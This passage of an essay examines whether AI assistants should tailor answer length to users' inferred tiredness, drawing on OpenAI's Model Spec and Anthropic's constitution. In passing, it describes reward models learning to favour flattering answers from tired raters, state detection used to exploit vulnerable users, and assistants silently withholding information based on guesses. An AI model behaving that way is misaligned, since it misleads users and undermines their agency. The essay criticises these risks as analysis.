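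OpenAI made a related commitment in an earlier version of its Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. It promised ChatGPT users easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information and limited what personalization may override. A copy of that version is on the Chinese developer site CSDN.

A training target that depends on the user's state would give tired and rested users different amounts of information for the same question, even if both answers included every warning. If night workers and caregivers are tired more often than others, they would regularly get less information. But identical answers don't produce equal understanding either. A developer should compare what tired and rested users understood and did afterward, and treat a gap between them as a failure even if the tired users were satisfied.

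The length of ChatGPT's answers can already depend on the user's plan. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), a collection of OpenAI's announcements, records that on October 29, 2026 the company made GPT-6 more concise in ChatGPT for people on the Free and Go plans and for those who had not signed in. It did not change the main GPT-6 model on the more expensive Plus and Pro plans. Shorter answers may well be better for many of the people who got them, but the change did not depend on those users' state.

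A system that can detect when users are vulnerable could also be used to exploit them. If tired raters check less, a reward model trained on their approval may favor confident or flattering answers, and a company could use estimates of users' states to time sales offers. Users may not notice. *Pingquanqi (平权器)* (Wang, 2026), a proposal for limiting the time AI agents take from their users, summarizes a study in which 34 participants came to see manipulative design as helpful. Wang proposes inferring users' states from their messages, capping the burden of each session and adding deliberate friction. Wang intends this to protect users, but the system would also manage their behavior based on a guess about their state.

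The developer could reduce this danger by using the user's state only to decide how the assistant presents an answer, never what it recommends. The developer could also base the reward on results, such as whether the laptop works, or on a rating that the same person gives the next day after some sleep. Neither restriction would stop a company that wanted to misuse the signal, so this objection is mainly an argument against collecting it at all.

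### When a request conflicts with an inferred need

If the mortgage borrower asks for a full comparison at 3 a.m., the assistant should give it, even if the system infers that they are too tired to follow it. The borrower may have an unstated reason for wanting the details. The assistant might still put the recommendation first and point out that the decision can wait until morning.

The opposite case is less clear, because an exhausted borrower who asks for one line at 3 a.m. might want more when rested. Strain can make reading harder, in which case a shorter answer is better, but it can also make people undervalue information they will need later.

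The worked model can separate the length that is best for a tired reader from the length they would choose. The best length is 50 words. If tiredness also makes the reader undervalue information by a fifth, they would choose 8/0.10 − 50 = 30 words. A reward model trained on tired people's choices would learn to favor 30-word answers. By the formula, the reader would lose only about 0.2 points, but the formula treats all words alike. The real loss could be larger if the missing 20 words were the ones about the exit fee.

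Philosophers distinguish soft paternalism, which interferes only when a choice isn't fully voluntary, from hard paternalism, which overrides even a considered one. Ordinary tiredness rarely makes a choice involuntary. At most, it justifies asking whether the borrower wants to decide tonight, or mentioning the exit fee in half a sentence, but it doesn't justify refusing to give the one-line answer.

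Advance consent avoids some of the difficulty, because the user weighs the trade-off while rested and the assistant doesn't have to guess which preference is the real one. For example, a user could tell the assistant, "After midnight, keep it short, but never leave out costs or deadlines." If the user then asks for more at 1 a.m., the assistant should still provide it.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

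OpenAI has published guidance on how its models should handle such conflicts. The first draft, described in *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024), counted response length as part of model behavior and told models to be thorough but efficient. An April version of the *Model Spec* (2025) put as many instructions as possible at the "guideline" level, where contextual cues or a user's history can override them without an explicit request. OpenAI said this was partly to avoid paternalism. But the same rule could let an assistant shorten an answer because of cues that a user never meant to give.

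OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company explained that models need to understand people's intentions in situations that their instructions don't address. It removed most of the detailed style guidance, and according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), style should now follow users' preferences more closely.

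Two of the five values in the updated Model Spec are relevant to tired users. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) says that care includes attending to people's circumstances, and that supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. For the borrower at 3 a.m., care might mean giving a shorter answer, while supporting agency might mean giving the full comparison they asked for.

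OpenAI addresses this tension in a passage that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. OpenAI warns against optimizing for "immediate approval", which is roughly what a rater's quick choice measures, and against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model may consider how a user would respond if they saw consequences they had overlooked or had a chance to think. For example, it can point out that the user might regret sending an angry email. But it should not act on its own guess about what the user would choose after more thought.

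By this standard, an assistant could offer an exhausted borrower a short answer and mention the exit fee, but it could not withhold the full comparison without saying so. The rules on context support the same conclusion. Mowshowitz reports that the model should adjust to a user's history without overgeneralizing from it or overriding the details of a request, and should work context in silently or naturally where possible. Silent adjustment seems fine for remembering that someone uses a Mac, but an adjustment for tiredness would be hard for a user to notice and correct if it were silent.

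Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model how to handle difficult cases. The angry email is a fairly easy case, since a single sentence of caution takes little effort to read. With a long answer, though, reading the caution takes up attention that the user is short of.

Anthropic relies more on judgment. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) explains that in most cases Anthropic wants Claude to understand its situation well enough to construct any rules the company might write, and to act well where such rules fail to anticipate something. An unusual combination of question, hour and person is one such case. This approach could give the borrower a better answer than any fixed default, but it makes it harder for users to predict when Claude will shorten an answer, and for outsiders to check whether it had a good reason.

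This kind of guidance describes intended behavior, which actual models may not match. OpenAI cautions, as quoted by KIberblick, that its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". A developer would have to test whether an assistant behaves this way with tired users. It is also unclear from the published principles whether either company's reward models take a user's state into account.

### Alternatives that need no guess about the user

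Three simpler approaches would help tired readers without detecting who is tired. The table compares them with a state-dependent target, using the values from the worked model.

| Approach | Mean value | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter default for everyone (93 words) | 4.0 | Rested readers have to ask for more |
| Same default, but half of each group sets its own best length | 4.5 | Tired people may not use the setting |
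| Raters judge under realistic load | 4.0 at best | Tired raters may choose carelessly |
| State-dependent target, 20% of readers misjudged, cautious lengths | 4.3 | Requires information about the user's state |

A shorter default is the easiest to justify because it gives tired readers most of the possible benefit and requires no information about them. OpenAI made this kind of change for some users in its October update. A default length that suits instructions for restarting a laptop could be too short for instructions on reinstalling its operating system, so the default should still vary with the question.

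If half the people in each group choose their best length, letting users set the length works as well as a cautious detector that misjudges about 14 percent of readers, and users don't have to reveal anything else about themselves. Assuming that half will do so is optimistic for tired people, who may be the least likely to open a menu.

Collecting ratings under realistic load would change the data but not the formula r(x, y). Some raters could judge answers after an hour of tiring tasks, or while keeping track of something else. If the proportion of raters under load matched the proportion of users under load, the raters' choices would ideally favor the 93-word compromise. But nobody knows that proportion among users, and a tired rater might pick the longer answer without reading it, which would make verbosity worse.

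A safer method would be to have these raters use an answer before they judge it. A tired rater who has to restart a simulated laptop with the 300-word reply will learn whether the instruction was easy to find, and the developer can record both whether the restart worked and which answer the rater liked. This costs much more per judgment, so a developer might use it to check the default length on a few hundred prompts rather than to train the whole reward model. Raters would also need fair pay and the right to stop, since the method deliberately exhausts them.

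A developer who has a good default and an easy way to change it could then test whether making the training target depend on the user's state improves results further. In the worked model, this could gain at most one point over the 93-word default, and misjudging who is tired would reduce that gain.
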